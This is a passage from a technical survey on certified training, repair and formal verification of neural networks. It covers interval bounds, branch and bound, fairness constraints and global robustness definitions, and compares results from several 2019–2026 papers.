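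"Every input" here means every input within the domain, and Goyal and colleagues set the domain's limits at the smallest and largest value of each feature in the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a household with a higher income than any in the data.

### Controllers: search first, then proof

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) search for violations during training and leave the proof that none remain until afterwards. Their controller keeps a pendulum upright with a weak motor while a disturbance pushes on it. Alongside the controller they train a second function $V$, which acts like stored energy. The goal is a large region $V(x)\le\rho$ in which, from every state and for every allowed disturbance, the next state is still in the region and $V$ rises by no more than a set allowance.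 If both conditions hold for one step from every state in the region, they hold for all later steps, but a single state that violates either condition would break this argument.

Training uses random states from a box and the worst violations PGD has found there. When PGD finds nothing for several consecutive rounds, the algorithm simulates the pendulum from a wider box and expands the region to cover the paths that settle. Once the region stops growing, the verifier α,β-CROWN searches for the largest value of $\rho$ it can verify. PGD checks each value first, because finding a counterexample avoids a long verification run.

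PGD found no violation in a region of area 13.1 (angle times angular velocity), and the verifier proved that a region of area 12.5 contains none. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the difference to looseness in the verifier's bounds. This is plausible, but violations that PGD missed could also explain it. Training took 6 minutes and verification took 26 minutes.

The certified region is 78 times as large as that of an older method based on matrix inequalities. Most of this gain comes from the verifier, which certified a region 51 times as large as the older method's before any training. The proof has two small gaps. The verifier skips a small ball around the upright position, where it cannot prove a strict inequality. It also checks only a box found by sampling the region and adding a margin, so it would miss any part of the region outside that box.

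### What a repair breaks

The network uses the same weights for all inputs, so a change that removes one violation can create errors elsewhere. The loop protects only the points on its list and whatever $J$ measures. The amount of damage depends heavily on the repair method.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) compares two ways to repair an ACAS Xu network that violated a safety property. One is fine-tuning, which is ordinary gradient training on the faulty inputs, and the other is a linear program that finds the smallest sufficient change to one layer. Fine-tuning made the network wrong on 650 of 5,466 test points that had been correct, while the linear program introduced no errors on those points. But the linear program's guarantee covered only ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional region, and the repaired network still violated the property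 on 290 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside those slices. In another task, with fog-covered images, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by up to 56 percentage points with one set of training parameters and by 3 to 8 with another.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, measured the damage on a much larger test set. Their networks have only 433 parameters and decide, according to four written rules, whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. The researchers planted flaws in 18 networks and counted how many correct decisions, out of about 417,000, each repair made wrong. In one method, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights and edited them directly, without data.

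| Repair | Correct decisions made wrong |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | median 32, at most 2,538 |
| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | median 3, at most 114 |
| Script that knows which rule is broken | none in 12 of 18 networks, at most 5,074 |
| Edits by Claude Opus 5.5, where it found the flaw | none in 14 of 16 networks, at most 18 |

Testing each repair on about 20 million further requests revealed one broken decision in each of two edits where the first 417,000 tests had found no damage. An edit meant to fix a flaw that did not exist did far more harm, breaking 2,018 decisions in a healthy network. Edits with very large weights also failed in 16-bit arithmetic, and most of these then sent every request to automated planning.

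If the old requirements are written down, the loop can include each one as a constraint and check it separately. For other behaviour, the repaired network can only be compared with the original on samples. In the ACAS Xu repairs by Boetius and colleagues, the typical network changed its advice on about 0.5% of a grid of more than 24 million inputs, or some 120,000 points. The comparison does not show how many of these changes were harmful.

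The repair that changes a controller least may be one that a verifier cannot check. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proposes ReachECO, which changed a controller's behaviour less than fine-tuning did, and both methods led to a proof of safety. Patches in the style of an earlier method, REASSURE, changed the behaviour even less, but those controllers have no proof because the verifier does not support the patched architecture.

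## Training with bounds that cover every input in a region

Another way to train a network is to compute a sound bound, a range that contains every output the network can give on a region, and to train until the whole range is acceptable. If the worst value in the range satisfies the constraint, the constraint holds at every input in the region. A counterexample search, by contrast, improves the network only at the points it finds, and showing that no violations remain requires a separate verification run.

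### Interval bounds on the spike network

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which pushes a box of inputs through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the box has centre $c$ and half-widths $r$. An affine layer $z\mapsto Wz+b$ sends it into a box with

$$\text{centre } Wc+b\qquad\text{and half-widths } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. The next layer takes the resulting box as its input.

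For the spike network from the first section, on the whole domain $[0,1]$, this gives:

| Unit | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Output weight | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.125)$ | [−0.125, 0.875] | [0, 0.875] | 16 | 14 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.25)$ | [−0.25, 0.75] | [0, 0.75] | −32 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.375)$ | [−0.375, 0.625] | [0, 0.625] | 16 | 10 |

The upper bound is $14+0+10=24$, but the true maximum is 2. Each row is exact on its own, and the error comes from adding the rows as if the units could vary independently. The first unit reaches 0.875 only at $x=1$, and the second is zero only when $x\le0.25$, so no input produces both values.

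The bound is therefore too loose to show whether the network satisfies $f(x)\le1$. Splitting the domain into smaller cells and bounding each one separately tightens it. With two halves, the upper bound is 8 on the left and 16 on the right. To the right of 0.375, where all three units are active and $f$ is 0, a cell of width $w$ has an upper bound of $32w$, so 20 cells of width 1/32 are enough to cover that part of the domain and prove $f\le1$ there. To the left of 0.125, all the units are off, so one cell gives the exact bound.

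No amount of splitting will prove the constraint near the peak, because the bound on any cell that contains 0.25 is at least 2, the true value there. Splitting can also fail when the constraint is true, because the method needs some margin between the network's peak and the limit. The repaired network from the previous section, with output weights 8, −16 and 8, has a peak of exactly 1. A cell of width $w$ that starts at 0.25 then has the bound $1+8w$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $w$. If the weights are 7, −14 and 7, the peak is 0.875, and splitting the domain into 56 equal cells proves the constraint everywhere.

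In $d$ dimensions, halving every side of every cell multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$. With cells of width 1/32, a unit square has 1,024 cells and a five-dimensional unit cube has 33.6 million. Splitting only the cells with the loosest bounds avoids creating many of these, but the number still grows exponentially with $d$, as it did for the grids in the section on theory.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split the region into cells. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two numbers. To the right of 0.375, the three linear functions cancel, so a single cell gives a bound of exactly 0. These methods need more computation per cell, and their bounds are still loose where a unit switches on or off inside the cell.

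### Certified training around samples

Interval bounds consist of ordinary arithmetic, so gradient descent can change the weights to improve them. Certified training does this for a box around each training sample. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it computes a lower bound on the amount by which the score of $y$ exceeds each other score, anywhere in the box. Putting these worst-case differences into the usual classification loss gives a verified loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$, with

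$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ \max_{\|z-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(z),y)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is again the radius of a neighbourhood. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the point that a PGD search finds, so the true worst-case loss lies between $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and the loss computed from the bounds. If every lower bound is positive, the network gives the right class throughout the box.

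Training starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually, because the bounds of an untrained network are so loose that they would otherwise dominate the loss. Sven Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2019, also gradually shifted the weight from the ordinary loss to the verified loss.

Surprisingly, loose interval bounds consistently train better networks than tighter bounds do. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reviews two explanations. The first is that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. The second is that interval training changes the network so that intervals become tight on it. The spike network illustrates how the second might work. To the right of 0.375 it outputs 0 by cancelling large terms, and scaling down its three output weights leaves this output unchanged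 but shrinks the bound in proportion. Interval training thus favours networks with little cancellation, which are easier to verify but can represent less. This may explain part of the loss in accuracy.

The best current methods reduce the pressure by giving up soundness during training. SABR propagates only a small box around the point that PGD found, instead of the full neighbourhood. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$. A low loss then no longer proves robustness, so a verifier has to check the network after training. For one published MTL-IBP network, fast-to-compute bounds proved robustness for 51.35% of test images, and a complete verifier, which can settle every case given enough time, raised this to 63.24%.

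### The cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right class throughout the neighbourhood. Clean accuracy is the percentage of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the main methods on a standard seven-layer network, with 300 training runs per method and task. They list two settings per method, and the table gives the one with the higher clean accuracy. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

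| Data and radius | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.55 | 93.89 |
| | SABR | 98.77 | 93.43 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.66 | 93.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 71.40 | 55.54 |
| | SABR | 81.96 | 64.11 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.95 | 63.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 52.59 | 35.09 |
| | SABR | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 55.29 | 34.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 | 20.79 |
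| | SABR | 42.10 | 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 | 30.45 |

Training with these bounds lowers accuracy slightly on handwritten digits and severely on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary training reached about 92% accuracy in the DL2 experiments, and *VanillaBench* (2026) lists an ordinary model that reached 99.37% in 2019. That model is far larger than the seven-layer network, so comparing the two overstates the accuracy lost to certification.

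Adversarial training, which uses only the PGD search and gives no proof of robustness, reduces clean accuracy much less than training with bounds does. The clean accuracy of the ten most robust models in each *VanillaBench* category is between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points lower than that of the median ordinary model.

Kaulen and colleagues found that older methods had looked worse than they were because researchers had tuned them poorly. At a radius of 8/255, the plain interval method from 2019 is still competitive, so seven years of work have brought little progress there. The table's figures are also somewhat too high because they come from training settings chosen on the test set, a common practice in this field that the table follows for comparability. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate data instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

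Two groups have since tried to improve the trade-off with a teacher, a second network trained adversarially. Melis and colleagues train the certified network to match, on attacked images, the teacher's outputs on clean ones, and also use interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) matches the networks' internal features instead. Both report better results than earlier methods, although Kaulen and colleagues warn that comparisons between single settings can mislead.

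The proofs take a lot of computing time. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the settings. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), Konstantin Kaulen describes complete verification as a major bottleneck for further progress. He contributed 60 test problems from six such networks, including some that a leading verifier could not solve in a substantial amount of time.

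All of these results concern neighbourhoods of individual images. Bounds around the training images don't apply to a new photograph, so each test image needs its own proof, as would any photograph from a user.

### ART: regions without samples

Nothing in the interval calculation requires a sample at the centre of the box. If the constraint does not depend on a label, the trainer can bound the network over any region that an engineer describes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, turned this into a training loop for whole-domain constraints. Its correctness loss for a cell is the distance from the worst output within the bounds to the nearest permitted output. Each round goes as follows:

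1. Bound the network's outputs on every cell of the region, and add up the correctness losses.
2. If the sum is zero and the network is accurate enough on the training data, stop.
3. Otherwise, take a gradient step that reduces the correctness loss and the ordinary loss together.
4. Cut the cells with the largest losses in half, each along the input that seems to contribute most to its loss.

A correctness loss of zero means that the bounds on every cell contain only permitted outputs. Since the cells cover the region, the constraint holds for every input in the region.

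Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny driving network that receives an object's speed and direction and chooses between "report" and "ignore". For any object in front of the car that is stationary or approaching, "report" must have the higher score. At the start, intervals allow "ignore" to lead by as much as 11.875 somewhere in this region. The true worst case is 6.375, for the fastest object at the edge of the zone. After one cut along each input, the largest bound among the four cells is 9.125, so at least 2.75 of the original figure was an artefact of loose bounds. Without splitting, gradient descent would spend effort on violations that do not exist. With it, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds and 76 cells. (If the two scores tie, the distance is zero but the constraint fails, so a strict inequality needs a small added margin.)

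For ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues used the tighter DeepPoly bounds and split the regions into as many as 5,000 cells before training. Of the 45 networks, 36 violated at least one of their safety properties. The original training data was not available, so they drew 10,000 random inputs for training and 5,000 for testing, and labelled them with the original networks' outputs.

| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) |
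|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that were unsafe | yes | 100 | 96.10 | 90.38 |
| | no | 94.44 | 94.45 | 87.88 |
| 9 that were already safe | yes | 100 | 96.25 | 93.82 |
| | no | 88.89 | 94.29 | 86.32 |

Training took 69 seconds per network with splitting and 58 without, so the extra precision added little time. Accuracy here means agreement with the original network, including, for the unsafe networks, any unsafe advice in the test set. The loss of accuracy is therefore clearer in the nine networks that were already safe, where the new network disagreed with the original on an average of 3.75% of inputs.

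Lin and colleagues also trained eight networks on counterexamples from a verifier. This mostly failed to make the networks safe, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the approach is difficult. But Boetius and colleagues later repaired all 34 of their ACAS Xu networks, for only one property, with a loop that searched for counterexamples and ended in a proof. The earlier failure probably came more from how Lin and colleagues trained on the counterexamples than from using counterexamples.

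ART does not always bring the loss to zero. In a second task, a network predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, and 500 constraints apply to neighbourhoods of particular data points. ART raised the number of proved constraints from 328 for the original network to 481, while accuracy fell from 99.87% to 96.83%. The other 19 remained unproved because the loss had settled in a local minimum. Without splitting, ART proved 420 and accuracy fell to 86.3%.

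### Bounds and samples on the same systems

Kong and colleagues, whose sampling theorem appeared in the section on theory, applied training with a guarantee for every input and training with a guarantee for almost every input to the same problems, so their results can be used to compare what each guarantee requires. The problems involve systems that move partly at random, and the task is to prove that a system will probably reach a goal region before it enters an unsafe one.

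The proof relies on a certificate, a function $V$ of the system's state that a neural network represents. It must meet four conditions:

- $V\ge0$ everywhere in the domain;
- $V\le1$ at every starting state;
- $V\ge\beta$ at every unsafe state;
- $V$ falls on average from every state outside the goal and unsafe regions.

A quantity that starts at 1 or less, is never negative and does not rise on average reaches $\beta$ with probability at most $1/\beta$. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least $1-1/\beta$. Proving a probability of 95% requires $\beta = 20$.

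The average rate of change, written $G$, combines first and second derivatives of $V$ with the equations of motion. A ReLU network has kinks where these derivatives do not exist, so Kong and colleagues use smooth sigmoid units. They write $G$ out as a network that shares its weights with $V$, and interval bounds can then pass through both. With a bar below for a lower bound on a cell $q$ and a bar above for an upper bound, the loss is

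$$\sum_{\text{all } q}\mathrm{ReLU}(-\underline V(q))+\sum_{\text{start}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\overline V(q)-1)+\sum_{\text{unsafe}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\beta-\underline V(q))+\sum_{\text{other}}\mathrm{ReLU}(\overline G(q)+\eta).$$

Each of the last three sums runs over the cells that touch the region named under it, and $\eta$ is a small positive number that makes the decrease strict.

Kong and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero, the certificate is valid. No term can be negative, so a zero loss means that every term is zero and each bound satisfies its condition. Every state in the cell then satisfies it too. They also prove a partial converse: if a network satisfies the conditions by some margin, the loss falls to zero once the cells are small enough. The converse does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network.

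During training, the program regularly splits the worst cells and merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. The sampled method freezes all but the last layer of a pre-trained certificate, then finds the last-layer weights that give the largest $\beta$ while meeting the conditions at a million random states instead of over cells. The table compares the two methods on a pendulum and on a random process that can have any number of dimensions. The figures in the last column hold with confidence $1-10^{-9}$.

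| System | Bounds: cells | Bounds: seconds | Samples: seconds | Samples: violating share at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 9,227 | 423 | 30 | 0.000056 |
| Process, 2 dimensions | 607 | 14 | 92 | 0.00013 |
| Process, 3 dimensions | 7,319 | 640 | 93 | 0.00013 |
| Process, 4 dimensions | 61,228 | 4,241 | 31 | 0.000056 |
| Process, 5 dimensions | 342,208 | 114,282 | 31 | 0.000056 |
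| Process, 10 dimensions | not attempted | – | 94 | 0.00013 |

In five dimensions, the proof covering all states took almost 32 hours, while the sampled guarantee took half a minute. The sampled runs used a single thread of an ordinary processor and the bound-based runs used a faster machine, so the gap could be larger on equal hardware. In two dimensions, the bound-based runs were faster for the random process.

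The sampled method took longer and gave a weaker guarantee in ten dimensions than in five. It had more weights to choose because the ten-dimensional certificate has 64 units in its last hidden layer instead of 16. Dimension was not the reason, since the certificate for the two-dimensional process also has 64 units, and its time and guarantee were nearly the same as in ten dimensions.

The small violating shares still allow large violating regions. Kong and colleagues drew 10% of the samples from each of the starting, goal and unsafe regions and 70% from the rest of the domain, so the violating share is not a share of volume. In five dimensions, a bound of 0.000056 allows violations in about 0.00008 of the volume outside those three regions. A cube of that volume has sides of 30, compared with 200 for the domain and 10 for the starting region. In ten dimensions, the cube would have sides of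 about 85. The guarantee therefore does not rule out a violating region that surrounds the starting region, in which case every path to the goal would have to cross the violating region.

The $1-1/\beta$ argument needs all four conditions to hold at every state. The sampled certificates give success probabilities of 99.7% or more, but only if the conditions also hold in the part of the domain that their guarantee leaves out. The bounds give a lower probability, 95%, but they don't need this assumption, so only the bound-based result is a proof of safety.

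Kong and colleagues also tested whether the last-layer step was necessary by keeping the pre-trained weights and looking for a solution at the sampled states. In every case, at least one sample violated a constraint, so no solution existed.

Training on the bounds also made the networks easier to verify. An earlier method by Grigory Neustroev and colleagues trains on samples and divides the domain into cells only afterwards, to check the result. It needed 92,911 cells for the two-dimensional process, compared with 607 for bound training, and ran out of memory in three dimensions. On the pendulum, it used five times as many cells as bound training but was about three times as fast.

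The same loss can train a controller together with its certificate, so that the controller learns behavior that the bounds can verify. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems and proved a success probability of at least 95% for each. The hardest system, which has three dimensions, models NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight. It took 23 hours and 167,411 cells. All four controllers succeeded in every simulation.

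### Fairness at one input and at every input

A decision about a loan should not change if only the applicant's gender changes. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, distinguish between two versions of this relational constraint. With $x$ for the ordinary attributes and $s$ for the sensitive one, a network is fair at one input $(x,s)$ if every other value of $s$ gives the same decision. It is fair over the domain if

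$$f(x,s_1)=f(x,s_2)\quad\text{for all } x,\ s_1,\ s_2.$$

Verification researchers call a constraint on training samples local and a constraint on all inputs global. Earlier certified training methods for fairness adapted robustness bounds, which cover only inputs close to a person's record.

Zhang and Sun try to guarantee fairness over the whole domain without computing bounds during training. They start from a network with tiny random weights and use an existing verifier, Fairify, to prove that it is fair at every input, which took between 2 and 38 minutes. Such a network is easy to verify because it has learned almost nothing. On an ordinary network trained on the same census data, Fairify processed only 21 of 16,000 parts of the input space in about three hours. It found 15 of them unfair and could not decide the other six.

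Training then replaces each person's sensitive attribute with a random other value some of the time. If $s$ has $k$ possible values, the true one survives with probability

$$\frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma}+k-1}.$$

Zhang and Sun choose $\gamma$ so that the weight changes that would make the network depend on $s$ cancel out on average. They argue that a fair network then stays fair, so the trained network needs no further verification.

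They tested the method on six datasets and counted how often changing the sensitive attribute of a person in the test set changed the decision. For datasets with several sensitive attributes, the table shows the results for gender.

| Dataset (attribute) | Fair decisions, ordinary training (%) | Fair decisions, new method (%) | Accuracy, ordinary → new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (gender) | 96.36 | 100 | 83.30 → 83.23 |
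| Bank marketing (age) | 84.19 | 100 | 89.00 → 88.51 |
| German credit (gender) | 87.00 | 100 | 75.50 → 75.00 |
| Compas reoffending (race) | 90.11 | 100 | 72.53 → 67.75 |
| Health records (gender) | 64.10 | 100 | 80.70 → 80.70 |
| Law school (gender) | 25.60 | 100 | 84.41 → 84.40 |

Training for fairness lowered accuracy by almost five points on Compas and by half a point or less on the other datasets. On the census data, it took only 2% longer than usual training.

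The argument for fairness at every input has a gap, because the central theorem establishes only that the network stays fair in expectation after an update. An actual update uses a limited number of random draws, so the unwanted changes cancel only approximately. Suppose one weight connects $s$ to the output, and random updates leave it at 0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. Its average is zero, but both possible networks depend on $s$, and people close to the decision threshold may get a different answer. More draws make such deviations smaller but don't remove them. Zhang and Sun ran the verifier on the initial networks but not on the trained ones.

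The remaining evidence comes from the test sets and covers only samples. With $\delta=0.000001$, the formula for a fixed network in the section on theory gives an upper limit on the rate of unfair decisions of about 0.2% from the 6,512 people in the census test set and about 7% from the 200 people in the credit test set.

The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, a network that never receives the sensitive attribute. Such a network satisfies this definition of fairness at every input without special training or a verifier, although it may still infer gender or race from other attributes. The table doesn't include its accuracy on the six datasets, so readers can't tell whether the new method is any better than leaving the attribute out.

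## Verifying trained networks over the whole input domain

A verifier checks a network after training, whatever the training method. Given the network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, it tries to determine whether the condition holds at every input in the region. Zhang and Sun did not include this step in their fairness training.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

To check whether $f(x)\le1$ on a region, a verifier usually searches the region for an input with $f(x)>1$. The search can be exhaustive for a ReLU network because the network is linear once the state of every unit, on or off, is fixed. The spike network's three units have eight possible combinations of states, but only four occur because the units switch on in order as $x$ grows. On each of the four pieces, a linear program finds the largest output exactly. For the repaired version with output weights 8,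 −16 and 8, the maxima are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which proves $f(x)\le1$. Interval bounds could not prove this with any number of cells.

With $n$ units there can be $2^n$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Modern verifiers avoid most of them with a method called branch and bound:

1. Run a quick search, such as PGD, for a counterexample.
2. Compute sound bounds on the output over the region. If they prove the property, this region is finished.
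3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by fixing one unit as on in one half and off in the other, or by cutting the input region. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on each half.
4. Stop when every part has a proof, when a counterexample turns up, or when time runs out.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that splitting the input region into smaller parts suits control tasks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which certified the pendulum controller described earlier, can compute bounds for thousands of these subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

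A verifier is sound if it reports a proof only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample. A verifier that uses only bounds is sound but incomplete, because a loose bound can fail to prove a property that holds. Branch and bound on ReLU states is complete, since the network is linear once every state is fixed. A complete verifier can still reach its time limit without an answer, and often does on hard problems.

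### Why some networks are hard to verify

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked by running the network once, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. *Reluplex* proved this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds, where each clause joins three conditions with "or".

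A short version of the argument uses one input $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ for each variable. A condition $\ell$ in a clause is either $x_i$ or, for "not $x_i$", $1-x_i$. Let

$$f(x)=\sum_{\text{clauses}}\min(1,\ \ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3)\ -\ \sum_i\min(x_i,\,1-x_i).$$

A ReLU network can compute $f$ exactly, because $\min(1,t)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-t)$ and $\min(x_i,1-x_i)=x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$. With $m$ clauses, $f$ reaches $m$ only if every $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A verifier that can decide whether $f(x)<m$ on the whole cube can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast algorithm exists for deciding this for every formula, and without one, any complete verifier must be slow on some networks.

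This result concerns the worst case. Boetius and Leue suggest that verification often works in practice because trained networks seem to use far fewer combinations of ReLU states than they could.

### Turning a relational constraint into an ordinary one

The procedure above looks for a single bad input, but a counterexample to a relational constraint is a pair or longer tuple. Boetius and Leue handle this by building a larger network around several copies of the original:

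1. A generator network takes a point from a box and produces the inputs to compare.
2. Each of these inputs goes into its own copy of the original network.
3. A checker network receives the inputs and outputs, and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when they satisfy the constraint.

The original network satisfies the relational constraint if and only if the combined network's output is at least zero everywhere in the box. This condition concerns one input at a time, so an existing verifier can work on it. The engineer writes the generator and the checker as exact formulas rather than training them.

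Take the requirement that an estimated price $f(s,u)$ never fall as floor area $s$ grows, with all other attributes $u$ unchanged. The generator takes two areas $a$ and $b$ and one set of attributes $u$, and puts the areas in order:

$$s_1=a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad s_2=b+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b).$$

These formulas swap the two values if $a$ is larger and otherwise keep their order, so $s_1\le s_2$ always holds. The two copies compute $f(s_1,u)$ and $f(s_2,u)$, and the checker returns $f(s_2,u)-f(s_1,u)$. A negative result means that the larger house has the lower price.

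When $f$ is the spike network and there are no other attributes, the combined network has two inputs and seven ReLUs, one in the generator and three in each copy of $f$. At $a=0.5$ and $b=0.25$, the generator produces 0.25 and 0.5, and the copies output 2 and 0. The checker returns −2, so the pair (0.25, 0.5) is a counterexample to monotonicity.

The printed version of this example in Boetius and Leue also lets the other attributes differ between the two copies. Two houses with the same floor area would then need the same price whatever their other attributes, so only a network that ignores those attributes could pass. The version above corrects this by giving both copies the same $u$.

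The same construction covers other relational constraints. For fairness, the generator produces one input for each value of the sensitive attribute. For the Lipschitz condition, the checker returns $L\|x-x'\|-\|f(x)-f(x')\|$, so it needs the inputs as well as the outputs. Boetius and Leue report no experiments. One weakness of the construction is that a verifier bounding each copy of the network separately does not use the fact that the copies are identical and often receive nearly the same input.

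### Comparing definitions of global robustness

If no small perturbation of any input may change the class, only constant classifiers are possible (see the first section), because a chain of small steps connects any two inputs. If each step may change every pixel of an image by up to 8/255, at most 32 steps lead from any image to any other. The argument applies to any connected domain and fails only if the domain consists of separate parts further apart than one step.

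A classifier from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* by Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) can be used to compare the alternatives. It has one input $x$ and two classes. Class A has score $x$ and class B has score 0, so the class changes at $x=0$ and the winner leads by $|x|$. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives the winner a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-|x|})$. Suppose $x$ lies between −3 and 3 and a perturbation can move it by up to 1.5.

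| Definition | Requirement for two inputs at most 1.5 apart | This classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No change of class | same class | fails |
| Bounded scores | no score differs by more than $\delta$ | holds for $\delta\ge1.5$ |
| Extra class | same class, unless either input gets "not robust" | holds if "not robust" covers −0.75 to 0.75 |
| One-sided threshold | same class if the first input's confidence is above $\tau$ | holds for $\tau$ of 82% or more |
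| Two-sided threshold | same class if both confidences are above $\tau$ | holds for $\tau$ of 68% or more |

Bounding the change in scores avoids any mention of classes. The bound does not directly show when an input keeps its class, but it implies a threshold. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the highest score falls by at most $\delta$ and any other score rises by at most $\delta$, so the class stays the same when the highest score exceeds every other by more than $2\delta$. An unchanged class does not imply a small change in scores, because a network's scores can vary a great deal without changing the class.

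The extra class works like a two-sided threshold, except that the network itself marks which inputs are exempt. Boetius and Leue see this as an advantage for images, because the network can mark meaningless noise as "not robust".

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's required margin between scores is a one-sided threshold, a type that Athavale and colleagues consider too strict for many systems. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. A one-sided threshold of 80% counts this as a violation. A two-sided threshold doesn't count it, which is reasonable if the system rejects every answer below 80% or sends it to a person.

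However, a two-sided threshold also allows a perturbation to turn a rejected answer into an accepted one. At $x=0.1$, the classifier above chooses class A with 52% confidence, so a system with a threshold of 68% would reject the answer. A perturbation can move the input to −1.4, where the classifier chooses class B with 80% confidence and the system accepts the answer. An attacker could use this to get a confident answer for an input that should have gone to a person. The one-sided threshold of 82% prevents this, because any input above it has the same class as all its neighbours.

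### Guarantees that cover no input

A threshold can also make a guarantee vacuous, meaning that it holds only because it covers no inputs. Suppose the same classifier only receives inputs between −1 and 1. Its confidence never exceeds 73%, so no input reaches a threshold of 80%. Robustness above that threshold therefore holds for perturbations of any size, even one that moves −1 to 1, although the class still flips at 0. A network that always outputs "not robust" also vacuously satisfies the definition with the extra class.

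In an extreme case described by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, a perturbation can replace the whole image, and the lowest threshold at which the network is robust is just above the highest confidence it ever gives. A threshold therefore means little unless it is compared with that highest confidence. Finding the highest confidence requires only one copy of the network, so it should usually be easier than proving robustness.

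A single input with confidence above the threshold, called a witness, shows that the guarantee is not completely vacuous. For images, though, the witness may be random noise. The share of real inputs with confidence above the threshold would indicate how useful the guarantee is in practice.

### From a few dozen units to two thousand

In 2017, verifiers could handle global robustness only for tiny networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, give two reasons. First, most ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a small neighbourhood, so the verifier does not have to consider both cases, but many more can switch over a wide domain. Second, comparing two inputs requires two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs and, in the worst case, squares the number of on/off combinations. Their verifier, Reluplex,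 could prove robustness near a single input for networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

They therefore recommended limiting the change in scores around one fixed input as a temporary compromise. Since the scores at that input are known, checking this needs only one copy of the network. They tried it on an ACAS Xu network at five inputs, with three limits for each input. Twelve of the 15 checks ended in a proof and three in a counterexample. Running times on a single machine ranged from five seconds to more than ten hours, even though each check covered only a small neighbourhood.

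Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen verified larger networks with a verifier called VHAGaR. Among the inputs whose class a perturbation can change, it searches for the one the network classifies with the highest confidence. That confidence is the threshold they want, because no perturbation can change the class of an input classified with higher confidence. A general optimisation program raises a lower limit on the threshold when it finds inputs whose class can be changed at higher confidence, and reduces an upper limit when it rules such inputs out. The user can stop it at any time and still have a range guaranteed to contain the threshold.

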